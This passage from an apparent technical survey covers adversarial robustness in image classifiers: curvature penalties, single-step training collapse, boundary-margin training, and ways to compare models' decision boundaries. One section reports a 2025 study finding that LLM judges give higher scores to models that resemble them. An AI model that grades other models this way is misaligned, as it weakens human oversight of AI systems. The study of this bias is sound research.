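| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

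CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, falling short by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. On SVHN, at 12/255, it reached 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for normal training. The adversarial training figures come from earlier publications, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen poor settings, or that adversarial training has higher-order effects that a curvature penalty misses. CURE also needed less computation per update, with two backward passes through the network compared with about ten for a strong attack.

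The CURE paper concludes that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust and is not just a by-product. Curvature fell as robust accuracy rose during CURE training, which fits that conclusion. But the curvature penalty could also have changed something else, and the apparent robustness might not have been real.

### How single-step training collapses

A network's loss surface can curve sharply near an image even when an attack fails to reveal it. If training uses a single-step attack that always moves 8/255 along the sign of the gradient, the network can learn to have a low loss at that point but a very high loss at 4/255. An attack that lands on the same point will then fail, although there are adversarial examples closer to the image. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking, because following the gradient at the image no longer leads an attacker to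 those examples.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) showed how badly this can go wrong. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the number of attack steps used in training. They then tested each network with a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

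| Attack steps in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |

Clean accuracy gives no warning of the collapse. A measure of local non-linearity does. Qin and colleagues searched the permitted range for the change δ at which a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong:

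γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

This error was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and 0.1 with four or more. A loss of 10 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005, so a straight-line prediction was useless with one or two steps.

Single-step training is much faster than multi-step training and does not always fail. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) calls the collapse "catastrophic overfitting" and reports that it can also occur with two popular remedies, starting from a random point and reusing gradients between updates. The paper proposes GradAlign, which penalizes differences between the network's gradients at nearby points. GradAlign prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training, but it takes longer because computing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

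Two later methods also rely on local linearity. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the error of the straight-line prediction. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplifies GradAlign to just adding random noise to the training images, and finds that this prevents the collapse. It attributes the effect to improved local linearity, after checking that ordinary data augmentation was not the reason. Single-step training therefore comes close to requiring a nearly linear loss, because a one-step attack can find the worst point only if one gradient is enough to predict the loss.

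### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues turned their measure into a penalty. The change in the loss at any permitted δ is at most

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ,

so a small slope and a small γ together keep the loss low throughout the permitted range. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both. CURE compares gradients at the two ends of a fixed step, whereas LLR searches for the point where linearity fails most. A network therefore has less room to look flat at one chosen point and bend elsewhere.

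They compared LLR with other methods on the same network, a WideResNet-28-8 with smooth activation functions, using three increasingly strong attacks at 8/255. TRADES, in the third row, is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
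| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training scored 2.5 points higher than LLR under the weak attack but 2.3 points lower under the strongest, so a study that used only the weak attack would have ranked them in the wrong order. Between the two attacks, adversarial training lost 8 points, while LLR and CURE lost about 3 each. The weak attack therefore overestimated robustness by less for the networks trained with an explicit penalty on non-linearity.

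CURE's robustness was real, though smaller than that of the other methods. In earlier tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered their WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that doesn't use gradients, and so isn't weakened by gradient masking, left it at 44.5%. Under the multi-targeted attack used by Qin and colleagues, a published CURE network had a robust accuracy of 37.57%, and their own version, trained with a better learning rate schedule, had 45.43%.

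The largest gain came on ImageNet at 4/255, where LLR reached a robust accuracy of 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%. LLR needed two attack steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The accuracy figures cover the first 1,000 test images and omit the multi-targeted attack, which would have had to try 1,000 classes per image. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared. LLR's robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues point out that changes of 16/255 are visible and can add recognisable parts of other objects to an image.

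In one experiment, training penalised only γ, not the slope. With two attack steps in training, the network reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. At first sight, this is the best evidence that low curvature is enough for robustness.

However, penalizing the non-linearity of the loss also limits its slope, because part of the loss Hessian depends only on the slope of F, the logit difference. Qin and colleagues prove that, for the usual loss and up to an approximation error, |δ·∇ℓ(x)| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.47.

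CURE and LLR can make a network more robust by moving its boundary away from the images, without making that boundary bend any less. For example, a linear classifier's boundary is already flat, but a penalty on loss curvature still shrinks ∇F, while the ordinary loss keeps the logit gap large. The margin is the gap divided by the size of ∇F, so if the gap stays at 4 while the size of ∇F falls from 8 to 4, the margin doubles from 0.5 to 1.

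### Flat but steep networks

Separating the two effects requires a network with low curvature and a steep slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) built such networks in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They measured curvature as the size of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the loss gradient, so that a network doesn't count as flatter merely because its gradients are small.

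They then proved that the curvature of a whole network is at most a sum over its layers, in which each layer's curvature is multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to and including it. To keep this sum low, they limited the slopes of the linear layers and replaced the ReLU with

(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2).

This function is close to a ReLU when β is large and close to the straight line x/2 when β is small. The network learns a separate β for each layer, and a penalty keeps β small. Training took 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with about five times for CURE or adversarial training.

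The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns give accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks with l2 changes of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient length | Relative curvature | Clean | Robust, 0.1 | Robust, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
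| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Training for low curvature alone cut relative curvature to about a quarter but raised robust accuracy by only around two points, while penalising the gradient raised it by more than 20. So low curvature is not sufficient for robustness in a deep network. It was not sufficient for Tanay and Griffin's overfitted SVM either, whose perfectly flat boundary ran very close to the images.

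Given the CURE row, the success of the original CURE experiment is also weaker evidence for the role of curvature than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed. CURE reduced the gradient by more than half, to the same length as the gradient penalty did, and the networks trained with the two methods were almost equally robust. The CURE network had higher relative curvature than the low-curvature network, which was hardly robust. Most of CURE's benefit in this comparison therefore seems to come from the smaller gradient.

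Curvature still had some effect of its own, so flatness is not purely a by-product, at least for the loss. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty left the gradient slightly longer but reduced relative curvature from 89 to 25, and it raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points at an l2 distance of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. A greater benefit at the larger distance is expected, because doubling the size of a perturbation doubles the rise in loss due to the slope but quadruples the rise due to curvature. Both distances are small, though. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 in an image of this size gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.7, and these results don't show how much curvature matters at that distance.

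Srinivas and colleagues retested the networks with two stronger attacks and found the same pattern. Under a targeted attack that adapts its own step size, the normal and low-curvature networks scored 22% and 24%, while the gradient penalty, CURE, the combined design and adversarial training scored between 50% and 55%. The same two groups appeared under an attack that uses only the network's outputs. CURE combined with a gradient penalty scored highest under the targeted attack, at 60.8%, though its clean accuracy was about 2.5 points below the normal network's.

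It is harder to settle whether low curvature is *necessary* for robustness. Srinivas and colleagues say that it is, citing a theorem that limits how much the loss can change within a given distance. The limit grows with the slope and the curvature. Such a theorem can show that a small slope and low curvature together are enough to keep the loss from rising much, but not that a network with high curvature must be vulnerable. High curvature can also mean that the loss rises steeply at first and then levels off, which works against the attacker.

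The experiments don't answer the question either. Every robust network in the table is flatter than the normally trained one, but the gradient penalty reduced relative curvature to a third even though it doesn't target curvature. None of these studies produced a network with small slopes and its original curvature. The experiments do suggest a practical limit, since robust accuracy was zero when the loss was extremely non-linear, as after single-step training.

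### Low-curvature activations

Srinivas and colleagues made networks flatter without adversarial training, whereas Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied the effect of making adversarially trained networks even flatter. They changed only the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input, and defined its curvature as the maximum of its second derivative. Among the smooth functions they tried, those with higher curvature produced trained networks whose loss Hessian had larger eigenvalues.

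One family of functions lets the curvature vary continuously:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(βx).

The activation function is a straight line at β = 0 and approaches a ReLU as β grows. Its largest second derivative is β/2. The table shows ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Singla and colleagues tested them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent from five starting points.

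| β | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 73.57% |
| 1 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 80.55% |
| 2 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 83.39% |
| 4 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 84.48% |
| 10 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 83.57% |

Low curvature almost closed the accuracy gap between training and test images, but only because the network did worse on the training images. Accuracy on test images did not improve, and the flattest setting had the lowest robust test accuracy. A nearly linear activation makes the network less able to fit complicated boundaries, including those the task requires.

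The benefit appears in long training runs. Adversarially trained ReLU networks often become less robust on test images late in training, even as they improve on training images. On CIFAR-100, a ReLU network finished training with 18.8% robust accuracy, and one with the β = 1 function, known as SiLU, finished with 24.3%. But when Singla and colleagues kept the best version from any point in training, ReLU scored 25.9% and SiLU 25.8%. Low curvature improved robust accuracy about as much as stopping at the right time did, and it gave slightly better clean accuracy.

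The same pattern appeared with leaky ReLUs, which have a corner instead of a smooth bend. Making the corner less sharp reduced the gap between training and test images, while robust test accuracy stayed between about 48% and 50%. So once adversarial training has flattened the loss, further flattening mainly acts as regularisation.

### Moving the boundary itself

Networks can also be trained directly on the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) worked out how fast the boundary moves relative to an image as the weights change. If an update raises the logit gap in favour of the correct class at the boundary point nearest to the image, that point now lies inside the correct region, and the boundary has moved away from the image. It moves by approximately the rise in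 the gap divided by the slope of the gap at that point. For example, a rise of 0.8 with a slope of 8 moves the boundary back by about 0.1.

They used this formula to track how the boundary moved in single updates of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting from one partly trained network with no robustness and another with a robust accuracy of 42%. Among images in the update's batch with an l-infinity margin below 8/255, the boundary moved away from most but closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

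The DyART training method adds a penalty that falls exponentially as the margin grows, so the images closest to the boundary count most. For speed, it replaces the exact boundary with a smoothed one that always lies slightly closer to the image. In the network without robustness, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the most vulnerable images with DyART, down from 29.2%.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of varied attacks that is less susceptible to false flatness than projected gradient descent alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 54.69% when trained with DyART, 54.28% with TRADES and 53.20% with adversarial training. At 16/255, TRADES scored slightly higher than DyART. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, DyART scored 18.02% and adversarial training 16.46%.

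DyART has no curvature penalty, yet the networks it trains are at least as robust as adversarially trained ones. Measuring the curvature of their decision boundaries would be a good test of whether flatness is a by-product of pushing the boundary away from the images, with no separate cause.

The difference between DyART and adversarial training is also small compared with the effect of more data. When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the training set, DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by nine points to 63.89%, and its clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%. Later methods have surpassed this 2023 result, so the scores of CURE (41.4% in 2018) and LLR (51.13% in 2019) are of historical interest. The experiments remain useful because they compare networks trained and attacked in the same way.

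## Comparing models by the labels they give

Researchers test whether two separately trained networks have the same decision boundary by giving both the same inputs and comparing the labels, because they can't compare the surfaces directly in 3,072 dimensions. This measures functional similarity, which is how alike the models' outputs are, rather than how alike their weights or internal activations are. The comparison can reveal differences only at the chosen inputs, so the choice of inputs strongly affects the result.

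### Agreement on test images

Two networks that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of test images, whatever their boundaries look like. Each is wrong on 5% of the images, so both are right on at least 90%. Raw agreement of 92% is therefore close to the lowest possible, even though it sounds high.

Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with that of two independent models of the same accuracy. One of them is error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would be expected to score

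c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The statistic k is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same inputs. For two models with 95% accuracy, c_exp is 0.905. If they never fail on the same image, c_obs is 0.90 and k is −0.05. If they share three of every five errors, c_obs is 0.96 and k is 0.58. Raw agreement therefore differs by only six points between models with no common errors and models that share most of them.

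Two runs of the same training program produce different models. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists random starting weights, the order of the training data and parallel computation among the causes. It uses the term "churn" for test inputs on which two models disagree. Two models can disagree on some inputs even when they have the same accuracy.

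### The order in which networks learn

Churn is much lower than independent errors would produce. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and recorded, for each image and epoch, the share of networks that classified it correctly. From early in training, most images were classified correctly by either nearly all the networks or almost none. As training continued, more images were classified correctly by nearly all the networks, and a network rarely misclassified an image it had already learned. The final accuracy was about 76%, so if errors were independent, most images would be classified correctly by roughly three quarters of the networks, and only about 0.06% of images by all 27.

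To compare the order in which networks learn images, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all epochs. Images learned early get high scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with a much higher error rate (45%, against 24% for ResNet-50). ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify and then learned others. Groups trained on different parts of a training set also learned to classify the images in a common test set in almost the same order.

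The shared order in which networks learn examples seems to depend on both the networks and the structure of real data. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a rather different order, with a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks. This suggests that the shared order does not come only from some images being easier for any learner. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the networks still memorised every training image, but in different orders. On points from two heavily overlapping normal distributions, the networks learned about as independently as the random baseline.

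The same study gives a good reason not to infer the boundary's shape from the labels that models share. Hacohen and colleagues replaced all the non-linear layers of a convolutional network with linear ones, which makes the boundary between any two classes flat. Early in training, the linear and non-linear versions learned to classify roughly the same images correctly. The non-linear version then learned more, reaching 56% accuracy compared with 43% for the linear version.

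The two ResNet-50s that Paiton and colleagues measured are an even clearer example. Their accuracies were 95.25% and 90.83%, so they must agree on at least 86% of test images, yet the adversarially trained one was much harder to fool. Agreement on test inputs shows that two models are functionally similar at those inputs, but it shows little about the shape of their boundaries or how far those boundaries are from the data.

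### Correlated errors in language models

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is also a classifier. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel values, but we can still compare the model's answers with another model's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a new measure because they found error consistency too crude.

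Suppose two models are right on the same half of a set of four-option questions and choose different wrong answers on the other half. Error consistency is 1, although the models disagree on half the questions. The new measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, which is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

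Let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options, the agreement expected by chance is

q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(n − 1).

The second term assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Like error consistency, CAPA is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. In the example, if both models are certain of every answer, the observed agreement is 0.5 and the expected agreement is 0.33, so CAPA is 0.25.

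Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that models derived from one another wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

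CAPA also depends on the models' confidence, which is a weakness when measuring this trend. If a model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Two models could therefore score as more similar just by becoming more confident in the answers they already gave. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

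Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. This could partly reflect accuracy, since better models also tend to resemble a good judge, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

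Larger models also gained less from training on a smaller model's answers when the two models were more similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing that similarity causes the smaller gains would require making models less alike without making them worse. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

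### A plane through three images

Comparing labels only on test images leaves most of the boundary unexamined. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared networks at points between images. They first showed that images made of random pixels are unsuitable, because a network whose output changes slowly enough gives nearly the same output on almost all of them. For example, DenseNet labelled such images "bird", while a vision transformer (ViT) labelled them "frog" or "automobile". Planes through such images show mostly large uniform regions.

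Their method uses planes through real images instead:

1. Choose three training images at random. They define a plane, and every point in it is a weighted blend of the three.
2. Mark out a rectangle in the plane that contains the three images and extends slightly beyond them.
3. Have both networks label 2,500 points in the rectangle.
4. Calculate the share of points to which both networks give the same label.
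5. Repeat for 500 sets of three images and average the shares.

The average is the reproducibility score. Here is a small example with nine points in one plane.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | cat | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | frog | frog | dog |
| Network B | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | frog | frog | frog |

The networks agree at seven of nine points, or 78%. If they agree at eight of nine points in a second plane, the score over both planes is 83%. Somepalli and colleagues describe the score as "intersection over union", but their formula gives the share of matching points. Intersection over union would divide the seven shared point-label pairs by the 11 distinct pairs in the two rows, giving 64%.

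The score isn't corrected for chance. Error consistency can't be used to correct it, because that measure needs correct labels and a blend of a cat and a dog has none. One can instead estimate chance agreement from how often each network gives each label. In the first plane, network A labels three points "cat", four "dog" and two "frog", and network B labels four "cat", two "dog" and three "frog". Independent networks with these frequencies would agree at 32% of points, so the corrected agreement is (0.78 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or about 0.67.

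### Seeds, architectures and optimisers

Somepalli and colleagues trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Pictures of the planes looked similar from run to run, especially for convolutional networks. The table gives the agreement between runs for three training methods. Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are common optimisers, and SAM modifies training to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. MLP-Mixer is a network without convolutions or attention.

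| Network | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |
| ViT | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |

Training a network twice produces only approximately the same model. Two ResNet-18s trained with SGD assign different labels to about one point in six. Given their accuracy, they must agree on at least 90.6% of test images, so they disagree more often between the images than on them.

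SAM gave the highest agreement for every network, though the gain over SGD was negligible for ViT. The paper also states that SGD is more reproducible than Adam, but this is true only of ResNet-18 and ViT. Adam scored slightly higher for the other two networks.

Architecture clearly affected the decision regions. Convolutional networks had similar regions whether or not they had residual connections. Fully connected networks, MLP-Mixer and ViT differed from the convolutional networks and from one another. In one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently produced an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Width also mattered, and the widest convolutional network, a WideResNet with 30 times the basic width, had the most reproducible regions.

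Some of the difference between families may come from accuracy, because less accurate networks can disagree more, both in the planes and on test images. Given the accuracies in the table, ResNet-18 and ViT must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images, although Somepalli and colleagues write that the two make similar predictions on test data but have very different boundaries. Accuracy can't explain all of the difference between families, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT but less consistent between runs. Comparing equally accurate networks would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of architecture.

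Somepalli and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a student network learns from a trained teacher's outputs. In almost every combination of teacher and student, the student agreed with the teacher more than an ordinarily trained network with the same starting weights did. The teacher's outputs therefore carry some information about where its boundary lies between the images.

### Fragments near the fitting threshold

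Agreement between runs drops sharply at a particular network width. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and trained ResNet-18s of many widths, from one filter in the first layer to the standard 64. As width increased, test error fell until the first layer had about four filters, rose to a peak at about ten and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes roughly where the network becomes just large enough to fit the noisy labels.

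To measure how broken up the regions are, they counted the connected patches of a single label in each plane and averaged over 1,000 planes. The count peaked sharply near the same width, and agreement between runs dipped there. Without wrong labels, the count still had a small peak, at a width of about seven, and agreement still dipped, although test error showed no double descent.

Wrong labels force a network to put some images in the wrong region. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the extra test error comes from unstable fragments that the network doesn't need in order to fit the data, rather than from the small regions around mislabelled images. The wide networks fit almost all the wrong labels too, with far fewer patches. Above a width of ten, test error fell while the distance to the boundary in random directions increased, even around mislabelled images.

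Patches that are separate in a plane may be connected in the full space, just as a flat slice through a tree can show disconnected circles of wood although all the branches join the trunk. Fragmentation in planes is therefore compatible with the connected regions that Fawzi and colleagues found by taking short detours. Later work has extended the count to a network's inner layers. For example, *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) does this using planes through three images of the same class. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the count for ResNet-18 changes little during training on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

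### Inputs on the boundary itself

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) presents DeepDIG, a method for generating inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two chosen classes and still resemble real images. DeepDIG first trains an autoencoder to alter images of one class, such as automobiles, so that the network labels them as another, such as birds. A second autoencoder alters the results so that the network labels them as automobiles again. This gives two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a point where the two class probabilities differ by less than 0.0001.

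The search fails if the network assigns a midpoint to a third class. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 71% of DeepDIG's pairs but only 12% of random pairs of training images. The straight line from an automobile to a bird usually passed through some other class. With a convolutional network on MNIST digits, the search succeeded for 99% of DeepDIG's pairs and 79% of random pairs. Karimi and colleagues checked by eye whether the generated images resembled real ones, and the CIFAR-10 images had lost their colours, so these boundary points may lie some way from the data.

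Karimi and colleagues generate boundary points separately for each network and use them to calculate how complicated its boundary is. They draw a line between two boundary points, sample the labels along it and divide the number of label changes by the number of samples. The label changes at most once if the boundary is flat and no third class lies between the points, but many times if the boundary is strongly folded. The results can be used to compare the complexity of two networks' boundaries, but equally complicated boundaries can still be far apart. One could test whether they coincide by giving one network's boundary points to the other and measuring how close its top two logits are.

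### Same statistics, different boundaries

Somepalli and colleagues found that architecture affects a network's decision regions. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary's distance and curvature depend much less on architecture than on the training method. These findings are compatible because Paiton and colleagues compared only convolutional networks, which Somepalli and colleagues also found to be alike.

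The studies also measure different things. Suppose an image lies at the centre of a square that extends 2 units in each direction. One model's boundary is a vertical line 1 unit to the right of the image, and the other's is a horizontal line 1 unit above it. Both boundaries are flat and equally far from the image, but the models give the same label to only 62.5% of the square. Independent models that each assign a quarter of the square to the second class would be expected to agree just as often. Architecture could therefore change where the boundary lies without changing its average distance or curvature.

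High agreement in the planes can also hide differences close to the images. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by about 0.3 per pixel value are about 17 apart in l2 distance, and neighbouring points in a 50 by 50 grid between them are about 0.4 apart. For nearly every image that Paiton and colleagues tested, the naturally trained ResNet-50 had a boundary within 0.25 of the image, in a direction that a plane through three random images would almost certainly miss. Two networks could therefore agree at most points in such planes and still be vulnerable to different adversarial examples.

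## Comparing models by whether attacks transfer between them

An adversarial attack searches for the directions in which a model's decision boundary comes closest to an image, so another way to compare two models is to test whether an attack made on model A also fools model B. If it does, B's boundary must also be close to the image in that direction. Researchers have used this test to explain why different networks share weaknesses and, more recently, to measure how similar networks are.

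### What a successful transfer shows

Suppose models A and B have flat boundaries, each 1 unit from an image, and the boundaries face directions 60 degrees apart. The shortest attack on A crosses A's boundary after 1 unit. B's boundary is 1/cos 60°, or 2 units, away along the same line. An attack of length 1.1 in this direction fools only A, while one of length 2.5 fools both. If the boundaries face directions 80 degrees apart, the attack has to be 5.8 units long to fool B, and at 90 degrees it never reaches B's boundary.

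A successful transfer shows only that the attack was long enough to cross B's boundary. If A's boundary is 1 unit away along the attack direction, an attack of length 5 transfers whether B's boundary is 1.1 or 4.9 units away. A failed transfer can also mislead, because an attack of length 1.05 doesn't reach a boundary at 1.1, even though the two boundaries are only 0.1 apart.

The result also depends on how vulnerable the target is. If B's margin is only 0.1, an attack on A of length 1 fools B even at 80 degrees, because it reaches B's boundary after 0.58 units. The shortest attack on B is slightly longer than 0.1 and cannot fool A. Transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence of transfer in the other.

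### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, avoided part of this problem by measuring the gap between boundaries directly. They trained a logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected neural network on MNIST, and again on DREBIN, a malware detection dataset. They moved in a straight line from each test input and recorded the distance at which each model's prediction changed. The gap is the difference between two models' distances along the same line.

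Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between a model's decision boundary and another model's in three directions: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the model assigns to another class. For most pairs of models, the gap was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary in all three directions. On MNIST, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away towards the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. The boundaries were therefore similar in ordinary directions as well as adversarial ones. Attacks on the SVM were an exception, with much larger gaps, which the researchers attribute to how their SVM handled more than two classes.

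They repeated the measurement with an ordinary neural network and an adversarially trained one. In the adversarial direction, the ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average. The gap between the two networks' boundaries averaged 0.63, compared with 0.32 when both networks were ordinary. An attack of length 5, the size they used, would cover both distances even if the gap were 3, so the measured gaps are much better evidence of similarity than the transfers themselves. A length of 5 is also large for MNIST. It is longer than the easily visible changes that moved nearly all of Tanay and Griffin's 3s and 7s across a linear boundary.

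Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training barely moves the boundary and instead makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. That was reasonable for adversarial training in 2017, which often used a single gradient step, but it does not hold in general. Paiton and colleagues later found that the boundary was much farther from images after adversarial training.

### How many directions two networks share

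The same paper estimates the dimension of the adversarial subspace, the space spanned by several perpendicular directions that all lead to misclassification nearby. For a flat boundary, geometry sets the maximum number of such directions. A step of length ε reaches a boundary at distance m only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least m/ε. The squared cosines of perpendicular steps add up to at most 1, so at most

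(ε/m)²

of them can reach the boundary. With ε = 5 and m = 1, that is 25 directions, and doubling ε raises the number to 100. The dimension therefore depends on the permitted size of the attack, and a large dimension doesn't require a complicated boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed sets of perpendicular steps around the loss gradient, each of length 5, and counted those that fooled the network. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44 directions fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. The figure of about 25 shared dimensions in the paper's abstract describes only the fully connected pair.

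Paiton and colleagues object that the directions were not perpendicular. Tramèr and colleagues clipped every altered image to the valid pixel range, which changes the perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, they found no pair of clipped perturbations at exactly 90 degrees.

The effect can be large on images with a black background. A black pixel can only get brighter, so clipping removes every negative change to it. Two unrelated random perturbations of a completely black image start out almost perpendicular, but after clipping they are only about 71 degrees apart, because both now brighten the image. Clipped perturbations can still span as many dimensions as before, but they share a common component, so counting them overstates how many separate weaknesses a network has.

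The objection affects the counts for digits and the claim about the dimension of the shared subspace. It doesn't affect the distances between boundaries, which Tramèr and colleagues measured along one line at a time, or their counts for malware. Each malware perturbation changed a separate group of features, so the perturbations were perpendicular. They found 42 such perturbations per input on average, and 22 of them transferred to a second network. So there is still evidence that two networks can share many adversarial directions, but not for the exact number in images.

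### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

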